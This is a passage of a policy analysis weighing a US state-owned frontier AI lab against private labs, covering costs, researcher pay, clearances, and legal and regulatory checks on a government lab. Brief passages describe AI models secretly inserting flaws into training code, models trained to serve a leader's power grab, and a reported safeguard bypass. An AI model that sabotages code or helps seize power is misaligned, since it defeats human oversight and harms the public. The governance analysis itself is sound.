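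The largest difference between a private lab and a state lab is revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had sales of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, so customers covered about 97% of its costs. The company also plans to raise at least $56 billion from investors by selling about 801 million new shares at $70–78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That is more than the Energy Department gets in a year. Taxpayers would have to cover nearly all the costs of a state lab unless it competed for the same customers, which would give its managers a commercial reason to release models early.

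### What a government could do about it

The government can borrow more cheaply than any company. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, describes rising interest costs at the companies that borrowed heavily to build data centres. But on a $43 billion purchase, a rate three percentage points lower would save at most $1.3 billion a year, much less than the $11 billion of lost value. Private labs also aren't short of finance. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first thing to hold them back.

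Federal land and power are more useful. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, for private AI data centres. It could reserve similar sites for a state-owned lab, and some already have guards and power lines.

The Defense Production Act also lets the president make chip companies fill government orders before others, much as the Manhattan Project used its top priority rating to get materials. The government used the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the short run, priority orders wouldn't increase the supply of chips, so every chip that went to the state lab would be taken from another buyer. Companies that lost chips would see this as a serious drawback. People who want frontier development to slow down might see it as the best argument for a public lab, since it is one of the few ways a public lab could hold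 back private ones.

Finally, the government could buy an existing lab, which would bring customers and experienced staff. PitchBook's research note, Rolfes (2026), *Anthropic*, puts the company's valuation at $965 billion, equal to almost five years of federal research spending. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the buyer would mostly get contracts and, in Anthropic's case, about $895 billion of spending commitments. Schneier and Sanders suggest waiting until investors abandon the companies and the shares become cheap. The government would still have to meet those commitments, renegotiate them or let the lab lose its computing.

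### Keeping pace or holding back

A low-case lab could be careful because it would have no customers to lose, and a two-month delay would matter little when it was already seven months behind. But it might not have the models that most need study. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If AI begins to speed up AI research that much, a seven-month lag could leave the state lab's best model far less capable than the leading ones. That would defeat Sitaraman and Pascal's hope that public employees would be the first to deal with a catastrophic model.

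A high-case lab could study such models as it built them, but it would face much the same pressures as the companies. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks strong market pressure is probably why it chose not to spend longer on a larger run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A state lab whose purpose was to stay level with the companies would have to follow them into that work, whatever its managers thought of the danger.

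The state lab's own spending would add to the pressure to keep running. Each idle week would waste about $200 million of a million-chip fleet's value, and Congress would want results. Hausman argued that the cost of an idle reactor encourages its owner to run it safely, because a regulator can shut an unsafe plant. If nobody outside the state lab could shut it down, the cost of idle chips would mainly discourage its managers from stopping.

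The government could avoid part of this choice by running a low-case lab and requiring companies to let its staff examine their newest models before the companies use them internally. The lab would still need many chips to run and modify frontier models, but it wouldn't have to compete with companies to build one. Private companies would still set the pace of development, so this would make development safer only if someone could act on what the lab found.

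## Who would work there

Paying 1,000 technical staff what Anthropic spends on its average employee would cost a state lab about $1.2 billion a year. That is an eighth of the low-case computing budget, so Congress could afford researchers more easily than chips. But federal pay limits are far below that average, and the Bell Report criticized them in 1962 for being below industry pay. Many of the best candidates also couldn't get a security clearance, or wouldn't want to work for the government at any salary.

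### What researchers earn

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most professional federal staff, stops at $197,200. Senior federal scientists can earn salaries of up to $228,000, and bonuses can raise their total pay to $292,300, the vice president's official salary (Kupor, 2025, *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*).

A contractor-operated laboratory can pay more than the civil service, but in practice the difference is small. In 2025 Livermore typically advertised jobs for experienced machine-learning researchers at roughly $145,000 to $220,000. It could have paid more, because the government would reimburse contractors for up to $671,000 per employee that year, and the law allows exceptions to that limit for scientists with scarce skills.

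Private labs pay mostly in shares. OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic's wages cost over $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026). These averages include sales staff and lawyers, and a few very large awards can raise them. Senior researchers at Google DeepMind usually receive $500,000 to $2 million, according to 钟 (2026).

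| Employer | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| US civil service, General Schedule | Up to $197,200 |
| US civil service, senior scientist | Up to $228,000 before bonuses |
| Livermore, experienced machine-learning researcher | Roughly $145,000–220,000 |
| Google DeepMind, senior researcher | $500,000–2 million |
| Anthropic, average cost per employee | Over $1.2 million |
| OpenAI, average share award alone | $1.5 million |

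The most famous pay figure, a $100 million signing bonus, is also the most doubtful. In 2025 Sam Altman claimed that Meta was offering bonuses of that size to OpenAI's researchers. An Anthropic co-founder backed this up, but Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received one and said the number combined several kinds of pay (宁, *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, 2026).

宁 argues that employers set this pay by what they would lose if a rival hired the same person. A good idea can also save a lot of computing. A researcher who found a way to cut 1% from the high-case training run would save about $47 million. A state lab would save the same amount, so paying that researcher $1 million would be good value for taxpayers too, though it would be hard to explain to voters.

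Suppose a researcher ten years past a doctorate has three offers. A federal lab offers the $228,000 maximum, Livermore offers $210,000, and a private lab offers $350,000 in salary plus $650,000 a year in shares. Over four years, before tax, they compare like this:

| Offer | Four-year total |
|---|---|
| Livermore | $840,000 |
| Federal lab | $912,000 |
| Private lab, shares become worthless | $1.4 million |
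| Private lab, shares lose half their value | $2.7 million |
| Private lab, shares keep their value | $4 million |

The federal lab would contribute up to $11,400 a year to the researcher's retirement savings, but its pension requires at least five years' service. Choosing the federal lab would cost the researcher about $3 million if the shares held their value, and nearly $500,000 if they became worthless.

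Researchers who already own shares in AI companies would face another problem. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from work that could affect their own investments, unless they sell those investments or get a waiver. At a lab competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, this restriction could cover most of the job. The rule is sensible for someone who will judge a rival's model, but it would make many of the best-qualified people sell their shares before they could start.

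Congress could set different pay limits for a state lab. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, funds itself through electricity sales and has paid its chief executive around $10 million a year. Such pay attracts political attacks. In 2020 President Trump called the chief executive's pay ridiculous and wanted to limit it to $500,000.

### Lockwood's objection to bigger cheques

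Glenn Lockwood doubts that higher pay would be enough. He knows both kinds of employer, because he worked at a Department of Energy supercomputing centre before leaving for Microsoft (as Data Center Dynamics reported). He had already chosen industry when he wrote his critique, which may have coloured his view of government.

Lockwood thinks a public lab would need competitive pay, a clear mission and a culture that supports its best people. He expects government to fail to provide that culture. He says agencies work by consensus, and so move at the pace of the slowest thinker. They also rarely dismiss weak performers, who can stay on salary with no important duties while their colleagues become discouraged. On pay, he thinks officials could not justify giving AI researchers more than the president, who earns $400,000. In his view, supporters of public AI treat expertise as something the government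 could easily buy.

Private labs' experience gives 宁 some support. According to figures he cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, despite some of the highest pay in the industry. Meta caused some of those departures itself when it cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025. Even so, very large offers clearly didn't give the company a stable research staff.

The weapons laboratories' experience is more mixed. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) found that the laboratories were struggling to recruit and keep creative staff, partly because of competition from industry. A year later their directors said hiring had improved, and credited a downturn in the technology industry and federal permission to raise pay, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Post COVID, recruiting okay, retention still challenging at nuke labs,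 directors say* (2024). But they still had trouble keeping the people they hired. Higher pay did help with hiring, at least while private firms were hiring less.

In *government's role in AI*, Lockwood suggests that public employers plan for turnover instead of fighting it. They could hire people for a few years at a time, as the Energy Department does with young researchers who prepare scientific software for its new supercomputers. Sabbaticals and joint appointments with companies could attract senior staff.

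The Trump administration's Tech Force does something similar across the government. It aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for one- or two-year terms, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Most earn $150,000 to $200,000, and some companies will lend experienced managers, Fortune (2025) reported. Short terms suit a software project better than a frontier lab, where each departing researcher would take knowledge of the training methods to their next employer. They would also keep staff from building up expertise over decades, as engineers at Naval Reactors did.

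### Clearances, publishing and location

American security clearances normally require citizenship, and many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. In a study of authors at a major AI conference in 2022, the research group MacroPolo found that 37% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. When Meta announced its superintelligence team in 2025, all 11 new researchers it named were immigrants, and seven had been born in China.

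Many of these people have since become citizens, so MacroPolo's figures understate the share who could legally hold a clearance. They would still face questions about parents and siblings abroad. Checks for a top-secret clearance were taking about eight months on average in 2025, and a researcher with other offers might not wait that long. That delay is also longer than the low-case lab's lag behind the leaders.

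A state lab could require security clearances only for its most sensitive work, much as Hamre proposed for the weapons laboratories. That would be difficult because the people who improve a model usually need to experiment on it, and its weights are what the lab most needs to protect.

Secrecy also makes it harder for researchers to build a reputation, because those working on a classified model might have nothing to show a future employer. This disadvantage has shrunk as companies have become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months.

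Location would also affect recruitment. National laboratory staff told FAS that remote sites and expensive housing made it harder to hire. Los Alamos is a small town in the mountains of New Mexico, while Livermore is within commuting distance of some San Francisco AI companies. An office near those companies would widen the choice of recruits but also make it easy for them to leave.

### The dismissals of 2025

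Secure employment used to be one of the government's main advantages over industry in recruiting. In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive removed about 260,000 federal employees through dismissals, buyouts and early retirement, according to Fortune. It also closed 18F, a unit that built software for other agencies. By the end of the year, the administration was recruiting technologists for Tech Force.

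That February the Energy Department dismissed probationary staff at NNSA. The Associated Press reported up to 350 dismissals, though the department gave a much lower figure. Within days, NNSA's acting head reversed all but 28 of them. Managers had trouble reaching some of the people they wanted back because the agency had already cut off their email.

Almost all of a new state lab's staff would be probationary employees, who are mostly recent recruits and have weaker legal protection than established staff. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing body, also lost probationary staff that spring. Lawfare warned that this would worsen the government's existing shortage of AI experts, who were already leaving for higher private pay.

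The scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore kept their jobs because they work for the contractors. The contractor that employed Lockwood also kept paying his salary during an earlier budget shutdown. This protection may matter more for recruitment than the somewhat higher pay, but it depends on the contractor having enough money to last until Congress acts.

### Public bodies that did recruit

Good researchers will sometimes accept much less money to work for a government, as some have at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on safety at OpenAI and led a safety team at Google DeepMind. In the advertisement *Research Scientist, AISI*, the institute claims to have assembled within a year one of the largest and most respected research teams. That claim is meant to attract applicants, but companies have let the institute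 examine unreleased models, which suggests they take its staff seriously.

The institute's top advertised package is £145,000 (about $190,000), according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. Of that, £68,770 is base salary and the rest is a special allowance for technical talent, which lets the institute pay far above the usual civil service rate without changing everyone else's salary. The institute also contributes nearly 29% of base salary, about £20,000, to the employee's pension.

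The institute also offers recruits influence. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, it promises them direct lines to the prime minister's office. Its usual security clearance requires two years' residence in the UK but not citizenship, so it can hire foreigners who have lived there that long. For some posts, applicants must be willing to go through stricter vetting.

The American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had a worse year. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to get in touch. In January the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the center could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By 30 September, none of its six teams was hiring, according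 to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. All employees must be US citizens.

Leadership of the US AI testing centre changed repeatedly. Chris Fall became director in April and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny and without a permanent leader.

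ABC News also reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd had questioned the White House in June about reports of an order to stop publishing test results (Budd 2026). NIST has since posted new guidance and an assessment of a Chinese model released in August, so the halt wasn't complete. But a researcher who joined to tell the public about dangerous models would have good reason to leave.

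The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes part of the problem to the centre's lack of a statutory basis and proper funding. It also cites federal hiring rules, which require rigid rankings of applicants and slow hiring. Britain's institute has no statutory basis either, so stable political support may matter more than legal status.

Wartime Los Alamos is the most famous case of scientists joining for the mission. Many came to an isolated site for roughly what they had earned before, because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. A strict citizenship rule would have kept out the European refugees among them. But the Army also sent well over a thousand drafted soldiers with technical training, and no private company was offering physicists far more money for the same work. Many of the senior scientists went back to universities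 within months of Japan's surrender.

AI researchers disagree about whether they face a comparable emergency. Those who think they do might accept a pay cut if they believed the state lab would be more careful.

### Letting the highest-paid leave

Schneier and Sanders aren't troubled by the pay gap. Under their plan to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic after a market collapse, researchers would receive civil service pay, and anyone dissatisfied could go elsewhere. They think staff would benefit from returning to the companies' founding purpose of developing AI safely for the public.

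The government could plausibly staff a state-owned lab at lower pay if the collapse happens. Researchers' shares would be worthless and no longer give them a reason to stay in their jobs, and the remaining employers might cut pay too. But Google and Meta can fund AI from their other businesses and might hire the best people immediately. China's labs would compete for some of them too. In a normal market, pay cuts would first drive out the researchers with the best offers, and the government would lose much of the talent that made the two labs it bought valuable.

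### AI in place of staff

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so a public lab might need fewer people than a private lab did a few years ago. A team of 200 would be much easier to vet than one of 1,000, and easier to fill with citizens. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, it would cost only $240 million a year.

So far, though, private labs have used AI to do more work and have kept hiring. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, according to 宁's figures. 钟 reports that DeepSeek, long known for its small team, planned in June 2026 to at least double every department. If AI lets one good researcher direct many agents, that researcher becomes more valuable, and private labs would most want to keep the same 200 people a small public lab would need.

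The lab would also need access to the best coding models, which private companies own. These companies usually forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, and they often use stronger models internally than they sell. A government could negotiate an exception, but the arrangement would be fragile. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. If a state-owned lab had relied on Claude for most of its programming, it could have suddenly lost much of its workforce.

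Models with public weights would avoid this dependence. Schneier and Sanders estimate that they are only a few months behind the leading models, but the best come from Chinese companies. An American weapons agency would have to worry that such a model might insert hidden flaws into the code used to train its successor. The agency could use its own model instead, but a lab that started seven months behind would then be doing its research with weaker tools than its competitors.

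### Testers and safety researchers

Britain's institute suggests that a government can hire people to test frontier models even if it can't hire enough to build them. Testing takes fewer people, and evaluators at a public body get to see models from several companies. A state lab would need both groups, and its managers might move testers onto a delayed training run when they were short of staff.

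At Los Alamos, many criticality safety specialists left before the director stopped plutonium work in 2013. A state AI lab that lost its evaluators should also stop work until it could replace them. If it used AI to do their work instead, it would need people who could tell when the AI's tests had missed something. A private company's model used for testing might share blind spots with the model under test, especially if the lab had also used the company's model to write the training code.

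The lab could also make private development less safe by hiring away the people who restrain it. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide. If a public lab hired 100 of them, it would take a sixth of the field. It would mostly attract those who cared more about safety than money, leaving their former employers with fewer people willing to object to a release.

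Giving up influence inside the companies would be a bad trade for researchers if they joined a low-case lab with access only to its own, weaker models. With access to the companies' newest models, they could compare several labs' work and report to someone outside the companies' management. Joint appointments would let them keep some influence inside the companies, but a researcher who expected to return to Anthropic would be a poor choice to judge whether its next model was safe.

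## Who could stop a state-run lab

Congress could stop a state-run AI lab by cutting off its funding, and the president could stop it with an order. Anyone else would probably find a state-run lab harder to stop than a private one. Courts are reluctant to overrule government policy, most regulators have little power over federal agencies, and secrecy would keep many people from learning of reasons to stop the lab.

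### What restrains each kind of lab

| Check | Private lab | State lab | Effect of classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | The EU can restrict a release; no American regulator has a settled power to do so | Could halt a run or release only if Congress gave one that power | Inspectors need clearances and can publish little |
| Courts | Can order a halt, usually after harm | Can order a halt if the lab breaks a specific law | The government can withhold evidence |
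| Funders | Investors can refuse to pay for a run | Congress can forbid spending on one | Few members know the details |
| Customers | Can leave, which rarely stops a run | The main customer may be the owner | Buyers can't compare test results |
| Auditors and inspectors general | Can't halt anything | Can't halt anything | Their public reports leave out the most important findings |
| Press and records law | Can't halt anything, and the public has no right to company records | Can't halt anything, but the public can request records | Secret records are exempt, and leaking them can mean prison |
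| Voters | Can elect people who promise regulation | Can replace the officials in charge | Voters can't judge work they don't know about |

The checks on private labs are weak too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. However, an auditor can only report problems. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

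Congress has stopped dangerous government work before. In 1992 it added a nine-month ban on nuclear tests to an energy spending bill. President George H. W. Bush disliked the ban but signed the bill, which also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since.

Members of Congress have to know about a project before they can stop it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about Hanford, a large plant in Washington state. The Secretary of War told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry.

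Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can demand documents and report to Congress. But the president can dismiss them. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Energy Department's. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

### Suing the government

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent, a rule known as sovereign immunity. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim compensation when federal employees are careless. The act allows no jury and no punitive damages. It also excludes harm suffered in a foreign country, so people abroad might be unable to claim if a state lab's AI agent broke into their computers.

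A bigger obstacle is the act's exception for decisions that involve a policy choice. Nearly 1,200 people sued over illnesses and deaths they blamed on fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. In 1984, a federal judge who had tried 24 of the claims ruled for the plaintiffs in ten, partly because officials had failed to warn people properly. An appeals court overturned those awards in 1987, holding that the Atomic Energy Commission's safety plans and warnings were policy choices, so the government was immune even if officials had been careless. Congress created a compensation fund in 1990.

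A decision to train a dangerous model, or to connect it to the internet, would probably look like a policy choice too. Precise rules would give victims a better chance. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit by the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the regulations required. The suit could proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific instruction. So a law requiring signed proof that a test computer was offline would help victims much more than one telling a lab to "manage risk responsibly."

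Victims could also sue a contractor that ran the lab, but taxpayers might end up paying. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Energy Department covers its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents, up to roughly $16 billion each, even if the contractor was grossly negligent. Landowners near Rocky Flats sued the contractors Dow and Rockwell in 1990. The companies settled for $375 million in 2016, and the department was responsible for reimbursing them.

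This arrangement makes victims more likely to be compensated, but it removes much of the contractor's financial reason to be careful. The Price-Anderson Act covers only nuclear accidents, but a 1958 law lets agencies make similar promises for other unusually hazardous defence work. A company asked to run a frontier lab would probably want such a promise.

Judges can stop unlawful government work even when they can't award compensation. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the National Nuclear Security Administration had not properly studied the alternatives before deciding to make plutonium cores at two sites. The agency settled in January 2025, agreeing to keep nuclear material out of its unfinished plant at Savannah River until it had completed a new study. But the law in that case only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so a judge could not use it to rule that a model was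 too dangerous to train.

Secrecy can block enforcement even of a law that clearly applies. In 1994 former workers at Groom Lake, the Nevada Air Force base known as Area 51, sued over the burning of toxic waste in open pits. They relied on the same waste law that had made the Rocky Flats raid possible. The lawsuit pushed the Environmental Protection Agency to inspect the base. But President Clinton then exempted the base from revealing classified information under that law, and the courts dismissed the workers' claims because the evidence involved state secrets.

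### Whistleblowers with security clearances

If lawsuits and inspections fail, the public may depend on someone inside the lab to speak up. Federal law protects civil servants who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but they can give classified information only to certain people, such as an inspector general. Intelligence agencies have separate and generally weaker rules. Contractors' employees have had similar protection since 2013, but it also excludes intelligence work.

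Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an engineer might struggle to prove that a danger from AI was "substantial and specific", as the law requires, because experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

It also suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for technical disagreements, in which three people review an objection, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. At an AI lab, a representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous. But nobody has established whether existing law protects people who use such channels.

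Managers could also punish a critic by taking away their security clearance. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review the reasons for such a decision. Later rules let employees complain to an inspector general if they suspect retaliation. A researcher who won such a complaint might still spend months unable to work before the ruling.

Officials who report problems in secret government programmes can face prosecution, as Thomas Drake did. Drake, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance programme and later spoke to a newspaper reporter. The government charged him in 2010 with ten crimes, five under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

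An employee who exposes problems at a private lab risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, but seldom prison. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups cited several whistleblower accounts in a letter urging the Senate to pass binding safety standards. Senators might never hear similar complaints from employees of a classified lab.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an example of a private owner refusing the state. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses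 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused two days later.

The disagreement mattered in practice because the law allows a lot of surveillance. For example, agencies can buy some records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. Anthropic's contract would have ruled out some uses that the law might allow.

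In March the department declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove it from its systems within 180 days. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. She said the department "could just stop using Claude" and that the measures seemed designed to punish the company (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

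The department had made its designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge one of the designations in the federal appeals court in Washington. A lawyer quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) thought Lin's order might not affect that designation. In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic again (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Four weeks later, the appeals court upheld the designation challenged there by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that using Claude in its systems posed a national security risk.

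Anthropic therefore kept its two bans but lost much of the Pentagon's business. By June the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing its Anthropic-based systems, according to MeriTalk. The company could afford to refuse because it had many other customers.

The refusal also had limited effect. The Cairo Review notes reports from early June that the NSA, which belongs to the same department, was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Pentagon could also turn to AI companies that accepted its terms. Private ownership makes a refusal possible but doesn't guarantee one. Private companies have helped with mass surveillance before. Three telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams for about 30 years, until 1975.

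### The restriction on Fable 5

When the government restricted access to Fable 5, it was restraining a private owner. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud business apparently alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, so the warning came from a company with reasons to want the model to succeed.

The government published no evidence for its concerns. The Cairo Review describes intelligence agencies, the White House, cloud providers and AI companies improvising the decision. A public explanation would have risked teaching people how to misuse the model, but an agency could have shown the evidence to an independent judge or commission. Without such a review, outsiders couldn't tell whether the restriction was sensible. They also had reason to doubt the government's motives, because it had been fighting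 Anthropic in court since March.

The restriction shows that officials can act quickly against a product they don't own. But it covered only access to a finished model, and it gave no one a general power to halt Anthropic's next training run or its internal use of new models.

### When the government is on every side

If the Department of War had owned Claude, Anthropic's refusal would have been an argument between an employee and a boss. The lab's director could have objected or resigned, but probably couldn't have sued. Hegseth could have replaced the director with someone who agreed to the two uses. If the department had cut the lab's budget, the lab would also have had no outside sales to support it.

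A problem like Fable 5's would also play out differently at a state lab. An official who distrusted the safeguards would have to challenge colleagues who had built them, perhaps while the military was waiting for the model. If the lab used its own data centre, no cloud company could report the problem. The public might learn about it only from a leak.

The ability to stop a state-run lab matters most if it is the only frontier lab. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders have always needed many people to cooperate with them, and that AI could remove that need. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders. In 1972, for example, the White House gave the head of the tax service a list of President Nixon's opponents to investigate, and he locked it in a safe. An AI system trained to obey the president might have started the audits.

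A president with sole control of the best models could also use them to watch opponents, tailor propaganda to individual voters or break into a rival campaign's computers. Much of this would be illegal, but the people who discovered it might work for the president. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to prepare for "internal power grabs" from the start. Belfield ranks national projects low out of a similar concern.

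Supporters of public ownership can reply that private power is even less accountable. Voters can remove a president, but they never chose Altman, Amodei or Elon Musk. Companies don't have to answer public records requests, and Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause without asking anyone. Davidson and colleagues also worry about company leaders, since a lab could secretly train models to serve its chief executive.

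That reply is persuasive about ordinary decisions, such as prices or which customers get access. It is less persuasive about seizing power, because a government already has police, soldiers and prosecutors, while today's AI companies can at least expose or compete with each other. Rivals would be a much weaker check if one company pulled far ahead, but a takeover that left a single state lab would remove them immediately. The argument about power therefore counts much more against a takeover than against a public option, in which a government lab competes with private ones.

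### A regulator with the power to stop it

Congress could answer many of these objections by creating a separate commission before the state lab begins its first large training run. The commission's inspectors would work at the lab's computing sites, see everything its staff saw and have the power to halt training, internal use or release. The Safety Board that advises the Energy Department has never had that kind of power. A technical authority inside the lab, like the Navy's, would still be useful, but its staff would ultimately work for the lab's owner.

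The commission would need protection from the president as well as from the lab's department. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) proposes a different commission, which would compare government AI systems' reasoning with the public's. It would be protected by rules borrowed from the US Sentencing Commission: neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats, members would serve staggered six-year terms, and the president could remove them only for good cause.

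Those rules may not be enough. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission despite a similar limit on removal. The Supreme Court let him remove members of other independent agencies that year while their legal challenges continued. A president could also leave seats empty, as happened at the Safety Board. If the law treated a missing approval as permission, an administration could disable the regulator by appointing no one.

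Congress should therefore forbid the lab to spend money on a training run above a set size until the commission has approved it. If the commission lost its quorum, large runs would stop until the president and Senate filled the seats. Officials who knowingly spent the money anyway could face prosecution under the Antideficiency Act. The Justice Department might decline to prosecute other federal officials, so the law should also waive sovereign immunity and let states or members of the public sue to enforce a stop order.

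A president would probably insist on some way to overrule the commission in a war. One model is the federal waste law, which lets the president exempt a government site if the country's "paramount interest" requires it, for up to a year at a time. A few days might be a better limit at an AI lab, because Groom Lake shows the danger of long exemptions that presidents can keep renewing. The president could also be required to sign each exemption personally, give Congress the reasons and announce that the exemption exists.

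The lab could report openly on safety without revealing how to build its models. Naval Reactors publishes workers' radiation doses while keeping its reactor designs secret. An AI lab could publish the number and type of incidents, the tests each model failed and every stop order, while withholding weights, training methods and dangerous test questions. The commission should decide what to withhold, because a lab under criticism has a reason to classify too much.

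The reviewing lab described earlier should get its money through the commission. If the same department funded both labs, it could punish the reviewer for an unfavorable report. The reviewer would still depend on Congress, and its staff might want future jobs at the state-run lab they were checking. But the reviewer could repeat that lab's tests for the commission, which inspectors reading the lab's own reports could not easily do.

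Even this system would miss some dangers, just as outside regulators missed the cat litter that made the Los Alamos waste drum burst. The commission would also be expensive and slow. Supporters of a national project would complain that it was helping China, and the complaint would have some merit if China were close behind. But the commission would be only a formality if it had to approve any run that might keep the United States ahead.

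### The same rules for private labs

Congress could apply most of these rules to private labs without buying one. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, comes closest to doing this. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception", in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

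The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people or organisations. If Claude broke into another company's computers during a test, the victim could seek compensation without the obstacles it would face in suing a federal lab.

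The two rival bills would rely less on government staff for inspection. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release but have independent organisations examine the models. Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use outside verifiers, and its revised version has no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have made each of the largest developers hire its own verifier, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The verifier would have had access to unredacted records and would have had to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. That is much better access than METR has usually had, but a verifier that wants the developer's business next year may hesitate to use it.

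There may be little need for private verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government staff could assess models faster and more independently, because there are only about five frontier labs. It makes this point while criticising OpenAI's proposed rules, which would not let a government evaluator block a model and would let a company release the model if the evaluator missed a deadline. Staffing would be a serious problem for the SAFE AI Act too, given the federal testing centre's troubles.

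Private labs can also lobby to weaken the rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. A state lab would have fewer lobbyists but more powerful allies, because its department could resist the regulator from inside the government, as the Energy Department did when it refused to give information to the Safety Board.

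The SAFE AI Act would probably work better against a private company, because the Commerce Secretary would be blocking a model the government didn't own. If the Energy Department owned the model, both departments would answer to the same president, who might already have promised the military a delivery date. A company could also challenge an unreasonable order in court, as Anthropic challenged one from the Pentagon, so the regulator would have to defend its evidence.

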